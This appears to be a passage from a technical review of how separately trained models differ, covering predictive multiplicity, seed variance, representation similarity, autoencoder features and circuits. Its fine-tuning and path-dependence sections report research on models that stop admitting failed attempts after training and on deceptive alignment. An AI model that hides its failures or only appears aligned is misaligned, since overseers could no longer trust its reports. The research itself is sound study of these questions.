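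Separately trained networks usually disagree less than that, because the same inputs are hard for each of them. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, reviews earlier findings that two such networks disagree about as often as each is wrong. These findings follow from a kind of calibration in which, for example, about 70 per cent of the inputs that 70 per cent of runs label "yes" really are "yes". For an input from that group, a random run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Two random runs disagree with the same probability, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The two figures match for every such group, so calibrated models with 90 per cent accuracy disagree on about 10 per cent of inputs.

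### Counting all the near-best models

Repeated runs find only the models that training tends to reach, and other models may be just as accurate. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He was concerned that if these models explain the data differently, nobody can tell from one of them which explanation is right. The Rashomon set consists of all the models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error.

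Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure how much predictions vary across the models in this set. They start from a baseline model, normally the one the developer would deploy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single other model replaced the baseline.

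Their example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features. The label is "yes" when exactly one feature is "yes", a rule that no linear model can represent. Four linear models tie for the best accuracy, 75 per cent. Errors are in bold.

| Features | People | True label | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | 25 | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| no, yes | 25 | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
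| yes, no | 25 | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| yes, yes | 25 | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

If A is the baseline, replacing it with any of the others changes 50 predictions, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. But every person's prediction changes under at least one of the others, so ambiguity is 100 per cent.

Discrepancy can't exceed 2R + ε, where R is the baseline's error rate and ε is the margin, because two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Here the limit is 2 × 25 + 0 = 50 per cent. Ambiguity can exceed this limit because it combines the changes from many models.

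Marx and colleagues applied these measures to COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, using an exact search over linear models. Among models within one percentage point of the best model's accuracy, one changed the predictions for more than 17 per cent of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44 per cent. They argue that the people affected should have a say in choosing the model and be able to contest its predictions.

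Many systems output a risk score instead of a yes-or-no answer. For these, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the people whose score changes by at least a chosen amount.

Because an exact search is infeasible for neural networks, *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) samples 100 models whose test losses are within 0.05 of each other, and finds an ambiguity of 38 per cent on COMPAS. The true figure may be higher, because a sample can miss models that would change other people's predictions. The sampled models often gave the two classes similar scores, so a small change was enough to reverse a decision.

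A bank can compare runs with different seeds to estimate how many decisions will change at the next routine retraining, but an applicant who wants to know whether an equally accurate model would have approved the loan needs the ambiguity measure.

### Image classifiers

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs for each source of randomness. Average accuracy was about 90 per cent. The average disagreement between runs was 10.7 per cent when only the starting weights varied, 10.6 per cent when only the data order varied, and 10.5 per cent when only the GPU's nondeterministic operations were left on. Varying everything at once gave 10.7 per cent, so the effects were not additive.

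To find out why, they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and kept every other random choice the same. After three passes through the data, one network was 41.3 per cent accurate and the other 30.9. The gap had almost closed by the end of training, but repeating the experiment with different weights produced about as much variation as any other source. Fixing only the starting weights therefore helps little, since any remaining difference can grow in the same way. Linear models stayed close together throughout training.

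Jordan did 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths, and argues from the results that most of the spread in accuracy is harmless. At the longest training length, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Jordan split the test images into two halves and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.03 points.

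The rest of the spread comes from using a limited test set. For calibrated models that answer yes-or-no questions, Jordan proves that this part of the variance is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test cases. With an error rate of 10 per cent and 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. A one-point difference between two seeds on such a test is therefore no reason to think that the higher-scoring seed produced a better model.

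The seed can still matter for individual cases. Of Jordan's 60,000 networks, 36 per cent classified one test image correctly and 61 per cent classified another correctly. The networks were about equally good overall, but the answer for either image depended heavily on which network classified it. If the images were loan applications, the choice of seed would make little difference to the bank's overall accuracy but could change the decision for some applicants.

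Jordan also found exceptions. Across fine-tuning runs of BERT-large, an older language model, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, almost all of it due to real differences in quality. Real differences were also larger when the test images came from a different source than the training images. Their estimated standard deviation was 0.03 points on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

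D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) had already centred their argument in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* on such differences. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Because the models do equally well on that test, how they behave on data from other sources may depend on chance.

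Fifty networks were trained on ImageNet with different random seeds but were otherwise identical. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies, and a network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of networks disagreed on 51 per cent of images, compared with 25 per cent for the same kinds of object in ImageNet.

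The networks were wrong about 74 per cent of the ObjectNet images, much more often than they disagreed, so they must have agreed on a wrong label for at least 23 per cent of the images. An assessor who uses disagreement to estimate error, as the calibration rule suggests, would underestimate the error on unfamiliar inputs.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar problems in medicine. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave almost equally accurate probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their accuracy clearly differed on the new one. Across ten skin-condition models, accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain, although the researchers call this result exploratory. A hospital that validated one of these models could not assume that a retrained version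 would behave the same way with the hospital's camera or patients.

### Pretraining language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. The set has ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Benchmark accuracy was stable across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size whose loss had suddenly jumped during training.

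The individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, this would mean two models choose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Measures of gender bias also varied considerably, but they attribute this more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences in bias.

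*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities from five training runs of each of these models, each with a different seed. At first, all the runs gave every token about the same probability. They became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then less alike between steps 256 and 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, they slowly became more alike again.

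The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the models were moving apart. Larger models came back together faster, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had begun. The models converged well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words they finished further apart than they had started, and they also remained less stable on nouns and verbs. That is a concern for anyone who uses such a model for facts, since names and technical terms are often rare.

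Researchers have fewer runs to compare for larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights. The experiment tested a short initial phase of training on artificial data, which raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points across the seeds. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that it either harmed or improved grammar.

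*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that chance alone can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent in models with 1.3 billion weights, as much as the gain from many proposed improvements. Training loss is much steadier, but it also varies between runs. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the starting weights or only the data order of a small model moved its loss by an average of 0.011 or 0.016, respectively. These shifts are as large as the differences of about 0.01 that researchers often treat as evidence that one training method is better than another.

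Repeating a very large run costs too much for most developers. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much scores vary between the last few saved copies of a single run. This gives a rough idea of the noise in a score, but the copies share the same starting weights and early training, so an assessor can't use it to find out whether another seed would have led to different behaviour. Developers who can afford only one pretraining run can still repeat the fine-tuning, as long as they report that the result leaves out variation from pretraining.

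### Fine-tuning and behaviour that matters for safety

Separate runs can differ more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and tried several changes to the data and method. They retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain.

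From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that each method would need about 11 seeds for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either. By contrast, the models reasoned in Greek with all three seeds.

Safety scores can also depend on the seed. *Fine-tuning* on ordinary instructions sometimes makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning the same model on the same data gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Some of that gap came from random choices in generating the answers.

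The most detailed study of a safety-relevant trait is *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* by Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026). They trained models by reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. All but the largest model had already learned to report failure. The reward depended only on whether the solution was correct, but it could still discourage these reports, because penalizing a wrong answer also penalized the admission that came with it. They then measured how often each trained model admitted its failed attempts.

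| Model and what changed between runs | Runs | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, order of puzzles and random sampling | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B, the same | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, only how the software grouped its arithmetic | 6 | 33–46% | 19–85% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, told in the prompt to report failures | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

In the first row, the admission rate varied 3.9 times as much as the success rate. The admission rate averaged 63 per cent after training, close to the 68 per cent before, so a developer who looked only at the average would have seen little change, even though ten models had become more likely to admit failure and ten less likely. In the third row, the training procedure was mathematically identical in every run, and only rounding differed. The evidence for larger models is less clear because their success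 rates also varied more.

Feng and colleagues also saved the complete state of a run halfway through and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later answers. In the most variable of eight such tests, the ten models' final admission rates ranged from 11 to 88 per cent. The typical test varied much less, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The results were similar for a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When the training examples included it without a rule for its use, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across models. When a marker in each prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Feng and colleagues conclude that behaviour varies most when training leaves it loosely specified. The Greek experiment, where the training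 data specified the language of reasoning, also fits this conclusion.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a small study of faithful reasoning, points to the same need for repeated runs. It compares a reward for accuracy with one for faithfulness, using three seeds for each. On its measure of behavioural dependence, the accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The spread between runs was larger than the difference between rewards, so one run of each could have put either reward ahead.

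### Path dependence

Alignment researchers discuss these results in terms of "path dependence", which the essay *path dependence in ml inductive biases* defines as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes during training can have large effects on how the model behaves in new situations. The order in which it learns things then matters, and an early intervention can have a lasting effect. Training with low path dependence leads to much the same behaviour whatever happens along the way.

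The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers whether training might produce a model that behaves well only because doing so serves some other goal. It analyses high and low path dependence separately because researchers understand too little about which solutions training tends to produce. High path dependence requires following how the model develops at each stage, while under low path dependence, general tendencies of the training method, such as a tendency toward simple solutions, matter more.

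When path dependence is low, a thorough test of one run gives an assessor good evidence about the next, but when it is high, every retrained model needs its own test.

The experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that path dependence has to be measured separately for each trait. The same runs were fairly consistent in solving puzzles but very inconsistent in admitting failure. Reinforcement learning may increase such differences between runs, because the model learns from answers it generated itself. If a model happens to stop reporting failures, its answers contain fewer such reports for later training to preserve. But nobody has shown that a tendency to deceive varies between seeds as admitting failure does.

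### Reducing the differences

The usual remedy is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models. Suppose 70 per cent of runs would approve an applicant. Two single models would disagree about the applicant 42 per cent of the time, but two ensembles that each take a majority vote of nine models would disagree only 18 per cent of the time. If the runs split evenly on an applicant, voting doesn't reduce disagreement.

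An ensemble of nine models takes nine times as much computation to train and run as a single model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed at run time by training a single language model to imitate an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement in loss, but the developer still has to train all eight models first. The imitating model also has its own random seed, and a lower loss doesn't establish that two such models would agree.

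Summers and Dinneen tested two methods that reduced variation between runs without lengthening training: a faster way of building ensembles, and averaging a model's predictions over altered copies of each image. Averaging over copies takes more computation each time the model is used.

Ahmed and colleagues instead changed the training objective by adding two penalties, one for sudden changes in the loss from one pass through the data to the next and one for uneven outputs on examples of the same class. With 20 seeds on CIFAR-10, this cut the standard deviation of one network's accuracy from 0.14 to 0.08 points. Tuning the penalties requires training with several seeds, which adds computation. Both penalties are also calculated within a single run, so steadier accuracy does not prove that separate models agree on individual images.

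A developer can more directly train against variation between runs in a particular behaviour. Feng and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model close to its starting behaviour, but only on failed answers in the correct format. Admission rates became much more consistent across runs. The penalty made the smaller models solve fewer puzzles, while the 7-billion-weight model solved slightly more. This method works only for behaviour that the starting model already has and the developer has thought to measure.

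A developer can also have the system decline to decide whenever near-best models conflict, and leave those cases to a person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* points out that the share of cases the system declines equals the ambiguity. With the linear models that Marx and colleagues tested on COMPAS, the system would refer 44 per cent of defendants to a person.

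## Comparing representations, features and circuits between runs

Suppose a bank retrains its credit model and every past applicant gets the same decision as before. A researcher who had worked out how the old model reached those decisions can't assume that the explanation fits the new one, because very different representations can produce the same outputs. The elephant of Braun and colleagues is an example of such a representation.

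### Conditions that tie the representation to the task

In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, raising a from 1 to 4 and lowering b from 1 to 1/4 quadruples the hidden activity ax without changing the output.

Now suppose random errors with variance σ² disturb both weights. For an input of 1, the expected squared error in the output is

σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴

For small errors, this is about 2σ² with weights of (1, 1) and 16σ² with (4, 1/4). A network that has to tolerate such errors therefore needs a and b to be equal, and a squared penalty on the weights also favours this. Noise in the input has no such effect, because a network with ab = 1 passes it on unchanged, whatever a is.

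Braun and colleagues prove general versions of these results for linear networks with one hidden layer. Solutions with the smallest total squared weights all have the same representation up to rotation and reflection, so the similarity between the representations of any two inputs depends only on the training data. Solutions that best tolerate errors in the weights also have the same similarities as one another, but these can differ from those of the smallest-weight solutions. Neither tolerance of input noise nor low error on new data restricts the representation in this way.

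The hidden representations of a non-linear network can also change while its predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activity until the representations of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same.

Whether ordinary training ends at one of the special solutions depends on the method. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained linear autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on the distances between inputs, within a preset tolerance, at any sample size. Gradient descent with small steps nearly preserves the starting imbalance between the layers, as it preserved a² − b² in the two-weight network, and more data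 doesn't remove that imbalance. With a squared penalty, runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

Shi and colleagues also trained image networks with a linear final stage. With the penalty and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on the distances. Without the penalty, all 96 pairs still agreed on which inputs lay nearest to each other, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. The linear theory may overstate how much runs differ in practice.

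### Recovering the factors behind the data

People often explain a representation by labelling its parts with real-world properties, such as an object's size or colour. The same labels will fit a second run only if training recovers the same factors each time, and a method that uses only the data can't guarantee this.

Suppose size z₁ and colour z₂ are independent, each follows the standard normal distribution, and together they determine an image. Define

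u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal, and they determine z₁ and z₂. A model built on u and v can therefore generate exactly the same images as one built on size and colour, even though u and v each mix size and colour.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that two or more independent factors with a density, whether or not they are normally distributed, can be mixed in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, using 50 seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. The theorem does not rule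 out methods whose built-in assumptions suit the data, but researchers would have to justify those assumptions.

Additional information can solve the problem. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) studies nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent factors from a nonlinear mixture. Its model also uses a second observed variable, such as a class label or a time, that affects the factors' distribution.

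Suppose that size has a variance of 4 and colour a variance of 1 in morning images, and the reverse in afternoon images. Then u and v have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the morning and −1.5 in the afternoon, so a model that requires its factors to be independent within each period cannot use them. Under Khemakhem and colleagues' conditions, the data and the extra variable together identify the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. Roughly, these conditions are that the mapping from factors to data loses no information and that the extra variable changes more than the factors' averages.

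### What outputs reveal about the last layer

Classifiers and language models have labels or next tokens to predict, and most of them end in the same way. The last layer turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and each label y has its own list, g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so for any two labels

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

With M suitable labels besides y₀, this gives M equations that determine f(x). A second network with the same probabilities has the same left-hand sides but its own label vectors. Equating the right-hand sides shows that one network's f(x) is a fixed linear map of the other's. Roeder, Metz and Kingma published this result in 2021 in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*.

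The result holds only if there are more labels than numbers in the last layer. GPT-2, an early language model, easily meets this condition with about 50,000 tokens as labels, but an image classifier with ten classes and a last layer of 512 numbers does not. The two networks must also give exactly the same probabilities for every input, which separate runs never do.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. Suppose two networks both label a picture "truck" with probability 0.9999. One gives "car" 0.00009 and "ship" 0.00001, and the other gives the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, is only 0.00018. But the log-ratio of "car" to "ship" is 2.2 in one network and −2.2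 in the other, and the representation depends on these log-ratios. In a simulation of their general construction, Nielsen and colleagues made two networks increasingly confident until the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the representations stayed almost completely uncorrelated.

They saw something similar in real training when they gave CIFAR-10 classifiers a last layer of only two numbers, which they could plot. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost identical test losses, 1.19 and 1.18. However, their probabilities differed, with a divergence of about 1.1, so this pair is evidence that equally good networks can have different representations, but not that networks with nearly equal probabilities can.

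Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between two networks' outputs, based on log-probabilities. If that distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the last layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of values in the last layer. Dissimilarity is at most 1, so with M = 2 the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25, and the distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55. With M = 1,000, ε would have to be below 0.0005. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other in both outputs and representations, so width may improve agreement in practice more than the bound guarantees.

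### Neighbour overlap and centered kernel alignment

Researchers can rarely determine from theory whether two representations match, so they measure how similar they are. One measure is neighbour overlap. For a given input, each model has a list of the k other inputs whose representations lie nearest to that input's representation. Neighbour overlap is the fraction of this list that two models share, averaged over all inputs.

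Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the overall geometry. For each model, subtract the average representation and make a table K of the dot products between all pairs of inputs. Then

CKA = Σ K_A K_B / √(Σ K_A² × Σ K_B²)

where the sums run over every entry in the tables. A score of 1 means that the tables are the same apart from scale. Neither measure changes if someone rotates a representation or enlarges all of it equally.

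The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each model represents six inputs by a single number:

| | cat | dog | car | truck | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

In both models, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the car's is the truck, and so on, so the neighbour overlap at k = 1 is 100 per cent. But the animals and the vehicles have changed places, which lowers CKA to 0.25. Conversely, CKA can be above 0.99 even when no input keeps its nearest neighbour, if two groups of inputs lie far apart in both models but are arranged differently within each group.

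CKA also falls if one direction of a representation is stretched relative to the others, so two last layers that are equivalent in the sense of Roeder, Metz and Kingma can score well below 1. An alternative is to predict one network's representation from the other's by linear regression. In simulations with linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that how well this worked depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and less on whether the two computed the same function.

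### Whether large models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks represent data more similarly as they become more capable, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. They gave vision models 1,024 pictures and language models the captions. The more capable the language model, the more each caption's nearest neighbours in that model overlapped with the matching picture's nearest neighbours in the vision models. If networks trained so differently converge, separate runs of one design should also converge.

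*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can score higher on similarity measures by chance. The average CKA between unrelated representations rises with the number of directions over which they spread. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01 if both representations spread evenly over ten directions and about 0.1 if they spread evenly over 100. Average neighbour overlap between unrelated representations does not depend on model size. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, or about 1 per cent for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the models have more layers.

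To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recorded the score of the best-matching pair of layers each time, and set τ at the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceeded. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, which they named the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

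Shi and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to differences in how strong the measures are. If two models agree on all distances between inputs, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every input's neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about distances, but its main evidence is an overlap of neighbours, a much weaker kind of agreement.

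They also question the correction for chance. The layer with the highest chance level sets τ, even if a different layer has the best match. For example, a small model with a best score of 0.30 and a τ of 0.10 would get a corrected score of 0.22. A larger model with a better match, 0.35, would get only 0.13 if one of its other layers raised τ to 0.25, so the correction would reverse the order of the two models.

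This happened with the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where correction changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction in all four families they tested. They had expected the LLaMA-1 trend to survive if they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best one, but it still reversed.

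Even neighbour overlap depends on choices that look minor. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. Without this step, the correlation between neighbour overlap and size in the BLOOMZ family changed from 0.84 to −0.92. The number of inputs also matters. Koepke and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that overlap fell sharply on large test sets. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 and still counted ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1 to 0.85 per cent. With more images, the ten nearest neighbours are closer, and two models are less likely to share them. Chance overlap fell by a larger factor, from 3.9 to 0.06 per cent, so the measured overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

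It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges, and several of the model families have only three sizes. The most relevant result in this dispute for separate runs of one design comes from a small comparison by Shi and colleagues. They tested four pairs of Pythia models with 410 million weights that differed only in their seeds, and the neighbour overlap stayed almost constant as the test set grew. Separate runs can apparently agree on neighbours at a much finer scale than a vision model and a language model do.

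### How many features recur across seeds

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders to identify what two representations have in common, which a similarity score doesn't do. A sparse autoencoder breaks a representation into features that a person may be able to recognise. It learns a large dictionary of directions, often many more than the representation has dimensions. For each input, it gives every direction a strength, keeps only the strongest few (32 or 64, say), and adds them up, weighted by strength, to approximate the representation. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the approximation as close as possible. The researcher then reads the inputs that activate a direction most strongly and names the direction, for example "jazz" or "fast food".

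The autoencoder is also a trained model with its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. They suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the model's activity rather than as a list of what the model uses.

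Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the outputs of one Google text-embedding model. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. Random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a match is very unlikely to occur by chance.

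| Features in the dictionary | Features kept per input | Features that match across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) |

The share of matching features falls, but the number rises about 38-fold. (The largest pair also keeps more features per input, so size may not be the only cause.)

Peng and colleagues explain this pattern by assuming that the model builds every representation from a few basic features, called atoms, drawn from one fixed set. They prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms still recovers the ones that occur most often in the data, provided the number of features kept per input is right. Larger dictionaries recover more atoms, including rarer ones, whose recovery depends more on chance.

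Peng and colleagues' other experiments fit this account. About 73 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. The figure was 60 per cent when they counted two features as the same only if they were active on the same texts. In the bigger dictionaries, features that persisted were usually more common in the data than those that didn't. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. In most cases, the collections shared almost none of the directions found by principal component analysis, which capture as much variation as possible.

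Small dictionaries sometimes merge several atoms into one feature. In the dictionary of 4,096 features, one was active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate features for them. A researcher who read only a few examples could easily mislabel the merged feature.

The experiments don't prove that atoms exist. Two autoencoders with the same design could share features because the method tends to produce them, and the theorem's guarantee covers only a small part of a large dictionary. An assessor should check whether a feature recurs across several autoencoder seeds before relying on it, especially if the feature is rare.

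### Several circuits in one network

The same difficulty arises with circuits even when training the model and the tool involves no randomness. Méloux and colleagues held the weights of an XOR network fixed, searched exhaustively for circuits, and found many that reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

Redundancy can cause this. Suppose two hidden units both detect a missed payment, and the output is "refuse" if either is active. A circuit with either unit alone gives every answer correctly. A researcher who stops after finding one of these circuits will conclude that the other unit does nothing.

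Starting from a hypothesis can still lead to more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also began with candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network whose activity matched each step. Several incompatible algorithms passed this test, and a single algorithm could match more than one part of the network.

### Modular addition

The best-known test of whether separate runs learn one algorithm is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 7 is 3 because counting starts again at 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to do it on a clock with 113 numbers. They found that the network places each number a on a circle, at an angle wa for some frequency w, and then adds angles with identities such as

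cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network does this for several frequencies at once and picks the answer that best fits all of them.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks use a second method, averaging the positions of the two numbers instead of multiplying their coordinates. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, so the line through 2 and 8 stands for the answer 4. Unlike adding angles, this method cannot distinguish between pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network needs its other frequencies to separate such cases. Small changes to the network's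 design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used both.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disputed this reading in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). They argue that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem combines partial answers. For example, if a sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11 on a 12-hour clock. In the networks, each group of units that share a frequency narrows down the answer, and the groups together identify it.

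These positions are closer than they seem. Both methods use circles and several frequencies, but they differ in how the network combines the two numbers. The shared description is enough to know what kind of calculation to expect in the next run, but predicting which inputs the network will handle poorly requires knowing whether it averages positions. Anyone who plans to edit particular units has to start again with each run, because Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the choice of frequencies varies with the seed.

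### Separating the model from the tool

When two explanations differ, the cause may be the models, the tool or both. In the experiments on autoencoder seeds, the model stayed the same, so all the variation came from the tool. Modular addition networks do learn different frequencies from run to run, but part of the disagreement over how many algorithms they learn is about how to describe those algorithms.

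Comparisons between models often mix differences between the models with differences between autoencoder training runs. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 131,072 features, on Google's model and on one from NVIDIA. About 11,000 features, or 8 per cent, were active on nearly the same texts in both. Two autoencoders trained on the same model would also have disagreed about many features, so the other 92 per cent are not necessarily differences between the models.

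A better design repeats both the model training and the autoencoder training. A researcher could train five models with different seeds and three autoencoders on each, which gives 15 pairs of autoencoders that share a model and 90 pairs that don't. If pairs with the same model share 55 per cent of their features and the other pairs share 50 per cent, most of the disagreement comes from the autoencoders. If the other pairs share only 10 per cent, the models themselves probably differ. The researcher should use the same measure for every pair, and it should compare the texts that activate each feature rather than the features' directions, because separately trained models have no common coordinates.

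Researchers can list every circuit that passes the test in one network before looking at the next, or at least repeat the search from different starting points. To test directly whether an explanation from the first run carries over to the second, they can use it to predict the effect of disabling the corresponding part of the second network, and then disable that part.

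## Whether uniqueness or reproducibility makes a system transparent

An explanation of one trained model is more useful if it also fits the next, but it is less clear that this counts as transparency. Lipton describes transparency in general as "some sense of understanding the mechanism by which the model works". Whether uniqueness or reproducibility makes a system transparent therefore depends on how much it helps people understand that mechanism.

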